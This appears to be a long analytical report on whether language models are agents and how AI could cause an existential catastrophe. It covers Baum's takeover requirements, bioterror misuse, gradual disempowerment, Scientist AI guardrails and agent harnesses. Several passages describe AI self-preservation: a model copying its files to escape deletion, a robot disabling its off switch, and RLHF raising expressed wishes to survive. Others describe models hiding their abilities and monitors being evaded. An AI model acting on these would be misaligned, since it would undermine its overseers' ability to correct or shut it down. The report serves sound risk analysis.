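The simulator view describes how a model behaves but does not explain what happens inside it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) proposes part of an explanation. What people write depends on what they believe and want, so a model can predict text better by inferring the author's probable beliefs and goals. Andreas claims that language models sometimes do this, at least roughly, and that these inferences affect what they write. In one of his examples, a model continues a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the text describes Pat as a physicist, the model writes that she expects them to fall at the same rate. When it describes her as someone who has never seen the demonstration, the model writes that she expects the ball to land first, and adds that she is wrong.

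Andreas also tested the idea in an artificial world simple enough to check. He generated an encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by a single author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including statements that contradicted each other. He then trained a small network to predict the articles, without labels showing who wrote each one.

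Of the new articles the network wrote, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the authors who believed everything. The network had learned to keep a single point of view within an article, although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself. A simple statistical test could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for the first kind of author, 89% of the time it wrote statements that such an author would write.

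The last result is the most important, because finding information inside a network does not show that the network uses it. In Millière and Buckner's analogy, someone throws wooden letters into a pond and a good enough instrument reads the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. To show that a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes, as Andreas did.

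Similar evidence comes from real text. In a 2017 experiment that Andreas describes, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether a review was positive, and it predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed that unit at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews accordingly.

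These experiments are only loosely related to scheming. Both used small networks of an older design, and neither tested whether a network represents a plan. Andreas also gives examples of larger models failing to write consistently as one author. In one text, the narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, then says her mother always made it for her when she was a child.

If the theory does extend to goals, it changes how to describe the copied files. The story would lead the network to represent a character who wants to avoid deletion, and changing this representation would change the commands the model writes. Andreas does not think the model as a whole is an agent, since it would represent different desires in the next story. But while this story runs, the representation would function as a goal. If the model also wrote different commands when those would better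 help the character escape, the running system would be an agent to some degree, as this report defines the term, even though the model has no goal that lasts beyond the text.

### More demanding accounts of agency

Other philosophers would say that the system in the story is still not an agent. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, by Maud van Lier and Gorka Muñoz-Gil, treats agency as a threshold. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil start from the idea that some things are "up to" an agent. It is up to a cat whether it scratches the sofa, but not whether it sheds hair. What an agent does depends on its accessible history (what it has learned and done as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways of acting that it has and can extend), and its environment. Each action in turn changes all three. An agent must also be able to form new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For example,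 a capuchin monkey that learns to get food by cracking things open with a stone may then try the stone on other objects.

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judge that the language models of 2024 do not meet this standard. They show what is missing by comparing two systems built around such models. In a simulated town created by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, each character records what happens to it and uses the record to make plans. One character, Isabella, had instructions to organise a Valentine's party. She invited nine others, three of whom invited more, and those who accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think one could argue that these characters are real agents inside the simulation, although Park and colleagues do not claim this. The other system, Coscientist, can search the web, read manuals, run code and operate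 laboratory equipment to carry out chemical reactions. But it has only those four abilities and starts afresh after each experiment, so van Lier and Muñoz-Gil class it as closer to a tool.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest building a system that has the first system's memory and the second's access to the real world, and that can learn or write new tools. They thought systems that met their conditions might exist by the time their article appeared.

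The copied model would probably fail this test at the moment it copied itself, since it had no history as an individual and had formed no goal from experience. It might pass later, if it kept records on its new server and found new tools, but that would be after the event people most wanted to prevent. The theory is about when people can treat a machine as a responsible participant in society, so this timing is not a flaw in it. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* recommends keeping fail-safes on systems that merely resemble agents, because people can rely on such systems but cannot trust them to understand why something is wrong.

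Barandiaran and Almendros set a higher standard, taken from theories that explain the mind through the living body. For them, an agent has to meet three conditions. It must produce and maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings. It must have norms of its own, so that some things are good or bad for it. And it must be the source of its interactions with its environment. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. It builds its own membrane, needs sugar to stay alive, and adjusts its movement to reach the sugar.

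In Barandiaran and Almendros's view, ChatGPT fails the first two conditions. Engineers maintain it, and it is unclear whether "ChatGPT" refers to the network, the text being processed or the hardware. It has nothing to lose if an answer is wrong, and people set the loss function that shaped it. It partly meets the third condition, because each token it writes becomes input for the next, so a model that writes out its reasoning partly directs itself. They therefore call what it does an operation, meaning a sequence of events that has a function for someone, and reserve "action" for what an agent does for its own purposes.

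By this standard, copying the files was an operation, and the program in the story faced no danger that mattered to it. But the coffee-fetching robot in the previous section had nothing at stake either, and it would still disable its off switch.

Barandiaran and Almendros do not mean their conclusion to be reassuring. They criticise people who call LLMs mere statistical processors and on that basis see believing the hype as the main risk. A language automaton, as they call an LLM, can take a goal stated in ordinary language, give commands to itself and to other models, and partly check whether the results match the goal. They also think it changes the agency of the people who use it. A hammer helps someone carry out an intention they already have, whereas someone drafting a letter with an LLM may work out what they want to say partly from its suggestions. They call this "midtended" agency,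 because the technology helps form the intention as well as carry it out. A person could therefore end up typing the commands in the story because a model suggested them, even without software that runs them automatically.

### Whether assistants have stable preferences

The simulator view would be less convincing if training gave an assistant the same preferences in every conversation. The game of 20 questions suggests that a model does not commit to a choice even within one conversation, but Shanahan and colleagues note that this is easy to fix by having the model write the object's name in a hidden note before the game starts. Models that reason in text before they answer can likewise write down a plan, which lets them stay consistent in a way that the chatbots of early 2023 usually did not.

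There is some evidence that RL gives assistants lasting tendencies. Shanahan and colleagues cite experiments by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which some RL from human feedback made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. One strange conversation cannot explain this result, because it was a change in how the models tended to answer. But the result concerned what models said about themselves, and a model can learn to say that it wants to survive without doing anything to survive.

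The characters in Park's simulated town behaved consistently from one day to the next, and people found them less believable when the researchers removed their ability to plan or to reflect on their memories. However, each character began with a written description of its personality (one was a pharmacist who loves to help people) and kept it in memory. The experiment therefore shows that software can keep a character stable, but not that the model has stable preferences when nobody has written them down.

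A test of an assistant's own preferences would have to remove such descriptions. Shanahan and colleagues suggest a method for distinguishing kinds of false statements, which could be adapted for this purpose. If a model is making something up, its answers will vary widely when someone regenerates them many times. If it has stored a wrong fact, it will keep giving nearly the same answer. A model playing a liar may also repeat its answer, but that answer should change with what the listener knows. In their example, a model plays a dishonest car dealer with two customers, one who knows only the car's mileage and one who knows only its age. The dealer has to lie to each about the fact they don't know, so an investigator who plays both customers can catch the lie.

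An experimenter could likewise offer an assistant the same choice many times, reword it, change the order of the options, and place it in unrelated tasks. If the answers varied with the wording, the assistant would have little preference. If they stayed the same, the experimenter could give the preferred option a drawback, such as a lower chance of finishing the assistant's task, and see whether the assistant still chose it. This last step matters because an assistant can repeatedly say that it prefers something without that preference affecting anything else it does. The experiments by Perez and by Park do not go this far, so they leave open whether assistants have preferences that would pass these tests.

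An assistant that passed might still only be playing a character, but it would play that character in every conversation. This would matter for safety either way. A scheming character in one story usually disappears when the conversation ends. But if training gave the assistant itself a preference for avoiding deletion, every copy of the model would have that preference, including the copies that can run commands.

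## Does it follow that a model which is not an agent cannot cause an existential catastrophe?

People who think LLMs cannot threaten humanity often rely, openly or not, on an argument with three premises:

1. Only a system that pursues goals through long plans could cause an existential catastrophe.
2. LLMs do not pursue goals through long plans.
3. Systems that people build from LLMs will not do so either.

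Suppose neither LLMs nor the systems people build from them had any goals. To conclude that they could not cause an existential catastrophe, we would still have to show that only a planner can cause one.

Something does not have to be an agent to cause an existential catastrophe, since the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs had no goal. Someone who argues that a non-agent LLM could not cause one can reply that software cannot do damage by physical impact, and that people respond to danger by isolating the sick, unplugging machines and moving away. A threat that does not adapt to these responses will probably leave survivors, whereas a planner can anticipate them. This is a good reason to expect an agent to be more dangerous than a tool with the same abilities, but the agent does not have to be the AI. Terrorists and governments also make long plans, and an LLM could help carry them out. The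 argument therefore shows at most that a non-agent LLM could not cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

### A program that only talks

In his 2023 Noahpinion post, Smith listed ways that humanity might die out fairly quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons, mass suicide and extermination by robots, and asked what an LLM could contribute to each. He thought it would be absurd for an officer to ask a chatbot whether to launch nuclear missiles. If a military did put AI in charge of launches, he expected it to use a program that works with numbers, so progress in LLMs would not add to the danger. He also saw no way for an LLM to control a robot, because robots do not act by reading paragraphs. The remaining ways an LLM might contribute were by giving advice and by persuading people.

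Smith conceded that an LLM could probably tell terrorists how to make weapons of mass destruction, but argued that it would have learned the method from books, papers or websites, where a determined terrorist could find it anyway. Smith also argued that cults and despots already talk people into destroying themselves. If a chatbot could talk somebody into releasing a bioweapon, a human fanatic eventually would too, and the remedy is to secure the weapons. Smith thought a rogue chatbot would probably first persuade people to do something less drastic, such as betting all their money on one company's shares, which would put everyone on guard.

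The argument about warnings applies only to a chatbot that misbehaves on its own, because a terrorist who asks for help has no reason to begin with a smaller crime. The argument about advice is stronger, but it assumes that anyone who can find a method can use it. A published method can be useless to someone who does not understand it, and a chatbot that answers their questions could change that.

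In 2026, Smith wrote in Noahpinion that he would still have been correct if he had said "chatbots" instead of "LLMs". He had overlooked that computer code is also a language, and in some ways an easier one to learn, because a computer can check whether a program works. A model whose code runs automatically can affect the world without anyone reading the code. His earlier reasons for dismissing most of the list depended on a person always reading the output.

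In 2023, one reader objected that hardly anyone who worked on AI safety thought the chatbots of the time would kill everybody, and that their worry was how fast the technology was improving and how hard it was to control. Smith had acknowledged that Yudkowsky was not talking about the products then on sale. But Smith also doubted that LLMs had brought more dangerous AI any closer, which now looks like the weakest claim in the post.

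### The study behind the "no existential threat" announcement

The University of Bath (2024) announced that LLMs "pose no existential threat to humanity" because they cannot learn independently or acquire new skills. It based this on a paper by Sheng Lu and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Bath, *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion adjustable numbers got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Such jumps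 worry people who study AI risk because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way, before anyone has thought to test for it.

Lu and colleagues suspected that many of these abilities came from in-context learning, or picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:", a model may continue with "pain" without being told to translate into French. Researchers often include such examples when they test a model, so a good score may reflect this one general skill rather than a new ability for each task.

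According to Berti and colleagues, Lu and colleagues ran experiments to separate the effects of examples in the prompt, instruction training and step-by-step reasoning. They tested four families of models (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. On all but two tasks, models given no examples showed no emergent abilities and did only slightly better than random guessing. The exceptions were a test of knowledge of Hinduism, which depends on memory, and a test of the grammar of nonsense words, which depends on a feel for language. Lu and colleagues concluded that instruction training improves performance in general but does not produce genuine reasoning.

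The announcement follows from this result only if we assume that an ability must appear without examples or instructions to be dangerous. There is no good reason to assume this. Suppose a model can plan a break-in to a computer network only when the prompt contains three worked examples. Anyone who can write three examples can use the ability, and a program could add them to every prompt. At most, the experiments show that people can predict what a model will do when nobody has prompted it to do anything unusual.

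An ability doesn't have to appear suddenly to be dangerous. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many apparent jumps in ability come from tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. When they counted how many tokens of each answer were wrong, the models' scores improved smoothly. Berti and colleagues object that this is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487 has only one token wrong but is out by 7,000. The dispute matters for forecasting, but a model that gets 80% of sums right can do arithmetic whether its progress was smooth or sudden.

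The models that Lu and colleagues tested are also old. The announcement predicted that larger LLMs were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". Berti and colleagues question whether the findings still apply, because OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions, better than human experts. That score makes the prediction look wrong, but it doesn't show how o3 reached its answers, and Lu and colleagues may still have been right about the older models.

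Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, made a more careful claim than the announcement's opening sentence. She said that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all", but that the evidence does not show that models have developed the complex thinking skills associated with specific threats. The experiments can support this narrower claim about the models they covered. Her co-author Harish Tayyar Madabushi went further and said it would be premature to regulate AI because of perceived existential threats. He accepted that people could misuse LLMs, giving fake news and fraud as examples, but the experiments did not test whether people could misuse them for anything worse.

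### Seven requirements for a takeover

Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, made a more careful case that LLMs were not yet dangerous. He compared what LLMs could do with a list of what an AI would need to take over the world. He took six capabilities on the list from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and added dangerous goals. He cautioned that the list might be incomplete and that an AI might not need everything on it.

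| Characteristic | What it means | What Baum found in the LLMs of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own abilities, for example by copying itself or rewriting its code | Models wrote practice problems that improved their coding, but such gains were confined to particular subjects |
| Strategizing | Planning towards distant goals against intelligent opponents | Poor results even on basic planning tasks |
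| Social manipulation | Getting people to help, knowingly or not | Some skill, especially at deception |
| Hacking | Breaking into computers to pursue its own goals | Useful to human hackers, but not able to run such operations alone |
| Technology research | Inventing technologies that give it power over people | Some help to human scientists, with a tendency to make things up |
| Economic productivity | Earning money, or making human workers unnecessary | Real gains for workers, but models too unreliable to run an economy |
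| Dangerous goals | Pursuing something that would lead to a catastrophic takeover | Unclear |

Baum combines the characteristics in a simple formula:

risk of takeover catastrophe = P(AI is able to take over) × P(takeover catastrophe, if AI is able to take over)

The first probability depends on the six capabilities and the second on the AI's goals. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that a model could take over and a 50% chance that it would then do so catastrophically. The risk is 0.5%. If better planning raised the first probability to 10%, the risk would rise to 5%, even though the model's goals had not changed. If the second probability were zero, the risk would be zero however capable the model was. People who feel safe because LLMs have no goals are assuming that the second probability is zero.

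Baum does not put numbers into the formula. The capabilities affect one another (for instance, a good liar can trick an employee into revealing a password), and nobody knows exactly what a takeover would require. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) likewise says there is no scientific way to calculate the odds of AI killing everyone.

Baum judged it unlikely, perhaps very unlikely, that the LLMs of the time could take over. He considered planning the most important capability for a takeover and also their clearest weakness. In one experiment he cited, researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that still make sense with the words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does. GPT-4 offered "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". He did not put the probability at zero, partly because a model might be hiding what it can do.

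An LLM that only recognises patterns in text, without understanding the world, might never form the idea of seizing resources, but Baum points out that it would probably be unable to take over anyway. A model that did understand the world might be able to take over, and its goals might then be dangerous. Because the same lack of understanding would make an LLM's goals harmless and leave it incapable of taking over, a single improvement could remove both protections. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects models to become far more capable without acquiring goals.

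Baum's example of a dangerous goal is one that leads an LLM to turn the planet into a factory for choosing better tokens. Pretraining is unlikely to produce a goal like this, for the reasons given in the previous section. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that models trained to imitate people tend to acquire roughly human goals instead, but that two dangers remain. First, RL rewards reasoning models for correct answers, much as it rewarded AlphaZero for winning at board games, and this may make them less like the people they first imitated. Second, having human goals has not stopped people from fighting wars over scarce resources, so it may not stop AIs from doing so either.

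Baum also said he would be much more concerned if LLMs were doing most of the leading research on LLMs. Other warning signs would be major progress in any of the capabilities in the table, or attempts by AI systems to gain power. If such signs appeared, governments might be justified in halting further development until the danger was resolved. Without them, he thought extreme measures could do more harm than good. Yudkowsky had called for countries to ban new LLMs worldwide and, if necessary, to enforce the ban by bombing data centres. Baum replied that this could increase the risk of nuclear war.

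These conditions make Baum's conclusion easy to update, and parts of it need updating. By 2026, according to Noahpinion, LLMs could write entire programs without supervision, which is relevant to both hacking and economic productivity. Baum also warned that studying LLMs alone could miss danger from larger systems, in which an LLM might handle persuasion while other software did the planning.

The formula leaves out the possibility that a person uses an LLM to make a weapon that kills everyone. No AI would have taken over in that case, and both numbers in the formula could be zero.

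### When a person supplies the goal

This possibility is now Smith's greatest fear about AI. In the scenario he describes in Noahpinion, a terrorist removes the safeguards from a model nearly as good as the best available and has it design a hundred viruses, each far more contagious than Covid and fatal to 90% of the people it infects. The model then writes a program that hacks into automated laboratories around the world, which produce and release the viruses. The model does much of the work, but the scenario doesn't require it to have the goal of killing anyone.

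Smith does not know whether this is possible. As evidence that AI is moving in that direction, he cites a test of how well people and models solve problems that come up in virology laboratories. Virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while o3 scored 43.8%. A written test cannot show that a model would enable an amateur to do the physical work, which takes equipment and practice. But the result weakens Smith's earlier comparison between LLMs and search engines, because someone whose experiment has failed may not know what to search for, while a model may be able to suggest what went wrong.

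Such help could matter even if every fact were already public. To use made-up numbers, suppose 200 people in the world would kill everyone if they could, and one person in 100,000 has the necessary skills. If the wish and the skills are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 200 ÷ 100,000, or 0.002. If AI makes the task easy enough for one person in 1,000, the expected number rises a hundredfold, to 0.2. The wish and the skills may well be related. For example, people who want to kill everyone may be unusually bad at long projects, which would make both numbers smaller. Safeguards would also stop some attackers. But the increase comes entirely from the AI's ability to help, so an AI without goals would produce it too.

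Whether an attack of this kind could cause extinction is a separate question. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works on national security, describes how he and two colleagues tried to answer it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether AI could cause extinction if it tried, and looked at nuclear weapons, diseases and climate change.

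The researchers concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if AI fired all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The researchers thought a combination of diseases could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the attacker would have to reach those too. Ordinary global warming would leave habitable places, even if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic people produce in a year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

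Diseases and industrial gases therefore remained possible routes to extinction, though very difficult ones. According to Scientific American, AI would need four things to succeed: an objective to cause extinction, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep going without human support. The last is necessary because some people would probably survive the initial collapse, and AI would have to keep attacking them.

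A terrorist could supply the objective, and an LLM could help with control and persuasion. Keeping the attack going would be much harder, because the terrorist and any helpers depend on the society they are destroying. Misuse of an LLM that is not an agent therefore seems more likely to cause a disaster with survivors than extinction. The industrial gases may be an exception, since they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years and would keep heating the planet after the attackers died. But someone would first have to produce an enormous quantity of them without being stopped.

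The sceptic can thus defend a weaker premise, that killing the last survivors would probably take an agent that can operate without people. This premise is compatible with an LLM helping someone kill billions. Vermeer does not rule out extinction, and he thinks developers might accidentally create an AI with all four abilities. He opposes shutting down AI development because people value its benefits and the danger is uncertain. He recommends measures that would help whether or not AI is involved, such as having fewer nuclear weapons and watching more closely for new diseases.

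Misuse could also cause an existential catastrophe without killing everyone. A reader's comment on Smith's 2026 post in Noahpinion describes AI that faithfully follows its developers' instructions and comes to run much of the economy and the armed forces. Whoever gives the instructions, perhaps the head of an AI company, could then seize power and keep it. This dictatorship could outlast earlier ones, many of which ended because soldiers refused to shoot or officials stopped cooperating, since obedient machines would do neither. The AI in this scenario would have to carry out long and complicated tasks, so much of it would count as an agent by this report's definition, but it would need no goals beyond those its owner gave it.

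### An economy that no longer needs people

People might also lose control without anyone trying to take it from them. Baum credits Paul Christiano (2019) and Andrew Critch (2021) with emphasising this kind of scenario. In it, a network of AI systems makes people richer, so they entrust it with more and more of the economy. Eventually the network can run without them, and they can no longer remove it without causing a collapse. In Baum's version about LLMs, companies use the models to automate one job after another until human oversight lapses. The models then behave more and more erratically, and people lose the resources they need to survive.

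Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how this could happen. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by providing it, and because the customer also has a job. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Competition would also push companies to remove people from decision-making, as described earlier.

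Governments also depend on their citizens, who pay taxes and serve as soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lived off taxes on AI companies to states that live off oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their people. An automated police force would not refuse orders, and with good enough surveillance it could break up protests before they grew. None of this requires an AI that seeks power, because each system could do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole lost influence. So Kulveit and colleagues think making each AI system follow its developers' intentions would not solve the problem.

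Kulveit and colleagues argue that one natural remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would make people dependent on the state just as it stopped needing their taxes and labour. The payments might continue for a long time, but people would have little power to insist on them.

How bad the outcome is depends on how far the process goes. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less say in what happens. This resembles the future Smith calls comfortably impotent, and it would be an existential catastrophe if it were irreversible. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs. AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and companies stop producing necessities for customers who cannot pay. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

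The weakest part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is the step from lost influence to extinction. An economy that had become vastly richer could probably feed everyone with a small fraction of its output, so people would starve only if nobody with control over resources chose to feed them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the choice to feed people would have to last forever, and people would have no way to enforce it. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* similarly argues, in reply to Vermeer, that once people have lost control for good, AI could take billions of years to carry out its plans. An economy that runs without people would also meet the hardest of Vermeer's four requirements. But an economy that merely stopped providing for people might still leave some of them farming poor land that machines don't use, so complete extinction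 seems to require either hostility or a use for every resource.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that the process would get that far. He argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People who see their influence shrinking may organise, and countries may adopt AI at very different speeds. Expectations can also change the outcome. Customers who expect a sound bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to take away their power may resist long before it does.

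Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and that states that rejected AI would fall behind their rivals. A strike puts pressure on employers only while they need workers, so resistance is far more likely to succeed early than late. Jedlička's historical examples show that people can shape how they use a technology, but in those cases the people who objected were still needed. He also expects that the conflict over AI could itself cause some of the greatest disruption. That would presumably be a disaster people could recover from.

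Gradual handover shows that an AI could cause a catastrophe without planning one. It is weaker evidence that non-agent models could cause one, because the systems that replace managers and soldiers would have to plan and act over long periods. The clearest exception is advice. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who keep the formal power to make laws but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean. A model that only answers questions could give all of this advice. If the politicians could no longer judge its answers and always followed them, they would have given up control to a system with no power to act.

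### Building AI without agency

People who argue that LLMs are safe because they only talk treat the lack of agency as a fact about the technology. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues treat it as something engineers would have to design. They worry that training models to imitate and please people, as companies do now, can produce goals, since people are agents. They propose a system called Scientist AI, which would be trained to explain the world rather than to affect it.

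Scientist AI would have one part that produces theories that might explain the available data, and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty. If two theories about a disease fitted the evidence equally well, and a drug had a 90% chance of working under one and a 30% chance under the other, the system should answer 60%. A system that settled on the first theory too early would answer 90%, which would be overconfident. Scientist AI goes further than Karnofsky's tool AI because its designers would also try to prevent goals from forming inside the part that does the calculating.

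Bengio and colleagues hope such a system could speed up scientific research. They also suggest using it as a guardrail for AI agents built by others. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if the probability was too high. This might work even if the agent was trying to deceive people, as long as Scientist AI predicted the consequences of the agent's actions well enough.

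The main objection is that users could add the agency back. Suppose a company wants to win a contract, and a short program asks Scientist AI how likely each of three actions is to succeed. It answers 30% for cutting the price, 45% for improving the design and 80% for stealing a rival's confidential bid. The program is written to carry out whichever action has the highest probability:

chosen action = the action *a* with the highest P(goal | *a*)

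It therefore steals the bid. Scientist AI has only given three accurate answers and still has no goal, but the company now has an agent made of Scientist AI and a few lines of code. This is a problem for the third premise of the argument at the start of this section, even if engineers could guarantee that a model had no goals of its own.

The guardrail could block the theft, but only if the company left it on. In Noahpinion, Smith expects economic pressure to remove people from any process that can run without them. The same pressure would push companies to remove a guardrail that slows down a profitable agent. The design also wouldn't stop a terrorist from asking how to make a weapon, so the system's owners would still have to control who could use it and which questions it would answer.

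These are objections to relying on Scientist AI alone. A model that never developed goals of its own would at least remove the danger of it deceiving its developers or resisting being switched off without being asked to. The remaining danger would come from people. Laws and access controls have a better chance against people than against an AI more capable than the people enforcing them, but they would have to cover the simple programs around the model as well as the model itself.

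## How is a language model turned into an agent?

The program that turned Scientist AI into an agent needed only a few lines of code. The harness around an LLM is longer, but its core is almost as simple. It lets the model write a command, runs it, shows the model the result and repeats.

### Fixing a bug, step by step

Suppose an online shop takes 10% off orders of €100 or more, but a customer who spent exactly €100 complains that she paid the full price. The owner asks a coding agent to fix this. The harness first prepares a text for the model with the owner's request, a list of tools (search the files, read a file, edit a file, run the tests) and the format for using each one.

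The model continues this text as it would in any chat. It might write a sentence about where the mistake probably is, then a command to search the files for "discount". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the end of the text, and runs the model again. Next, the model writes a command to read the file that the search found. The code in this file applies the discount when the total is "greater than 100", which leaves out a total of exactly 100. The model writes an edit that changes the condition to "at least 100", and the harness applies the edit to the file.

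Next the model outputs a command to run the tests, which are small programs that check whether the shop's code works. One test fails because the code that prints invoices, in a second file, makes the same comparison separately. The model reads the error message, corrects that file and runs the tests again. They pass, so the model writes a short summary for the owner. The summary contains no command, so the harness stops.

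Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, write what the model has to go on at step *t* as a list:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

Each o is something the model observes, such as the owner's request or a test result, and each a is something the model writes. Some of what it writes is reasoning, which changes nothing outside the text but affects what the model writes next. The network stays the same during the task, so everything the agent has learned about the shop's code is in this list.

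The harness also determines whether the agent has direct control over the shop's files or has to ask the owner before each edit.

### Memory, subtasks and several agents

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long task eventually exceeds that limit. The harness can ask the model for a summary and continue from that, but a summary loses detail. A commenter on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a 2023 post by the AI safety researcher Seth Herd, ran into this problem while playing long games of Dungeons & Dragons with ChatGPT. The commenter used a second copy of the model to cut the least important parts of the conversation after every exchange. The second copy could also keep a permanent record of the state of the game.

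Today's coding agents use similar methods. According to Herd's *My research agenda and work* (2026), they keep notes and lists of subgoals, and the harness periodically puts the current goals back into the text. Other agents have a searchable memory. The software converts each note into a list of numbers, and notes with similar meanings get similar lists, so the agent can find a note about "refunds" when it is working on "returned goods".

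An agent can also hand a subtask to another agent. The harness starts a new run with its own text and a narrower instruction, often using the same model. In the shop example, one agent could look for every place where the code compares an order total with 100 while another fixes the first mistake. Each has more room for its own work, but has only the information the other passes on. If the first agent does not pass on that the shop also sells in dollars, the second will not look for those prices.

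A second agent can also check the first one's work. Herd proposed in 2023 that a separate copy of the model should review an agent's actions before the harness carries them out. He regards the "auto mode" in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, as a minimal version of this. Such a review can replace some of the owner's approvals, though Herd thinks a highly intelligent model could probably get around it.

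### From ReAct to Auto-GPT

Researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting separately before Yao and colleagues combined them in a method called ReAct. They showed PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, a few worked examples that used both. In one experiment, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or give its final answer. It correctly judged whether claims were true 60.9% of the time, compared with 56.3% when it could only reason. On questions that required facts from several pages, it did slightly worse with ReAct, answering 27.4% correctly, compared with 29.4% when it could only reason.

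Yao and colleagues also found different mistakes when they read a sample of wrong answers to the second set of questions. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model could only reason, and for none when it could search. But 47% of the failures with search were reasoning errors, and the model often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and commands. The method did much better in a text game about household chores, where it beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points.

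*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later found that the model did well in the household game because the examples closely resembled the task, not because it mixed reasoning with action. Even replacing words with synonyms could hurt its performance. The loop let the model act but did not make it good at planning.

Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, two programs released in 2023, put GPT-4 in a loop of this kind and let it choose its own subtasks. According to Herd's post, BabyAGI took about three days to make, and GPT-4 wrote all the code. Someone soon named a copy of Auto-GPT ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity, but it made no progress.

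Both programs also struggled with harmless tasks. Another commenter on Herd's post tried them for a few days and found that they went off track even when writing a series of blog posts from a list. In ordinary chats, the commenter had constantly corrected the model without noticing how much this helped.

### Why long tasks failed

An agent that is usually right can still fail at most long tasks. If it has to get every step right, its chance of finishing is the chance of getting one step right, multiplied by itself once for every step:

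chance of finishing = (chance of getting one step right)ⁿ, where n is the number of steps

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A small improvement in an agent's reliability at each step can make much longer tasks possible. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing a 693-step task.

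An agent can sometimes repair a mistake, and one mistake can make others more likely, but the calculation ignores both possibilities. In the shop example, the agent missed the invoices at first but corrected them after a test failed. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 5% of its steps and repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes. Only 0.5% of its steps then do lasting damage, and its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 8% to about 78%, ignoring the extra steps that repairs take.

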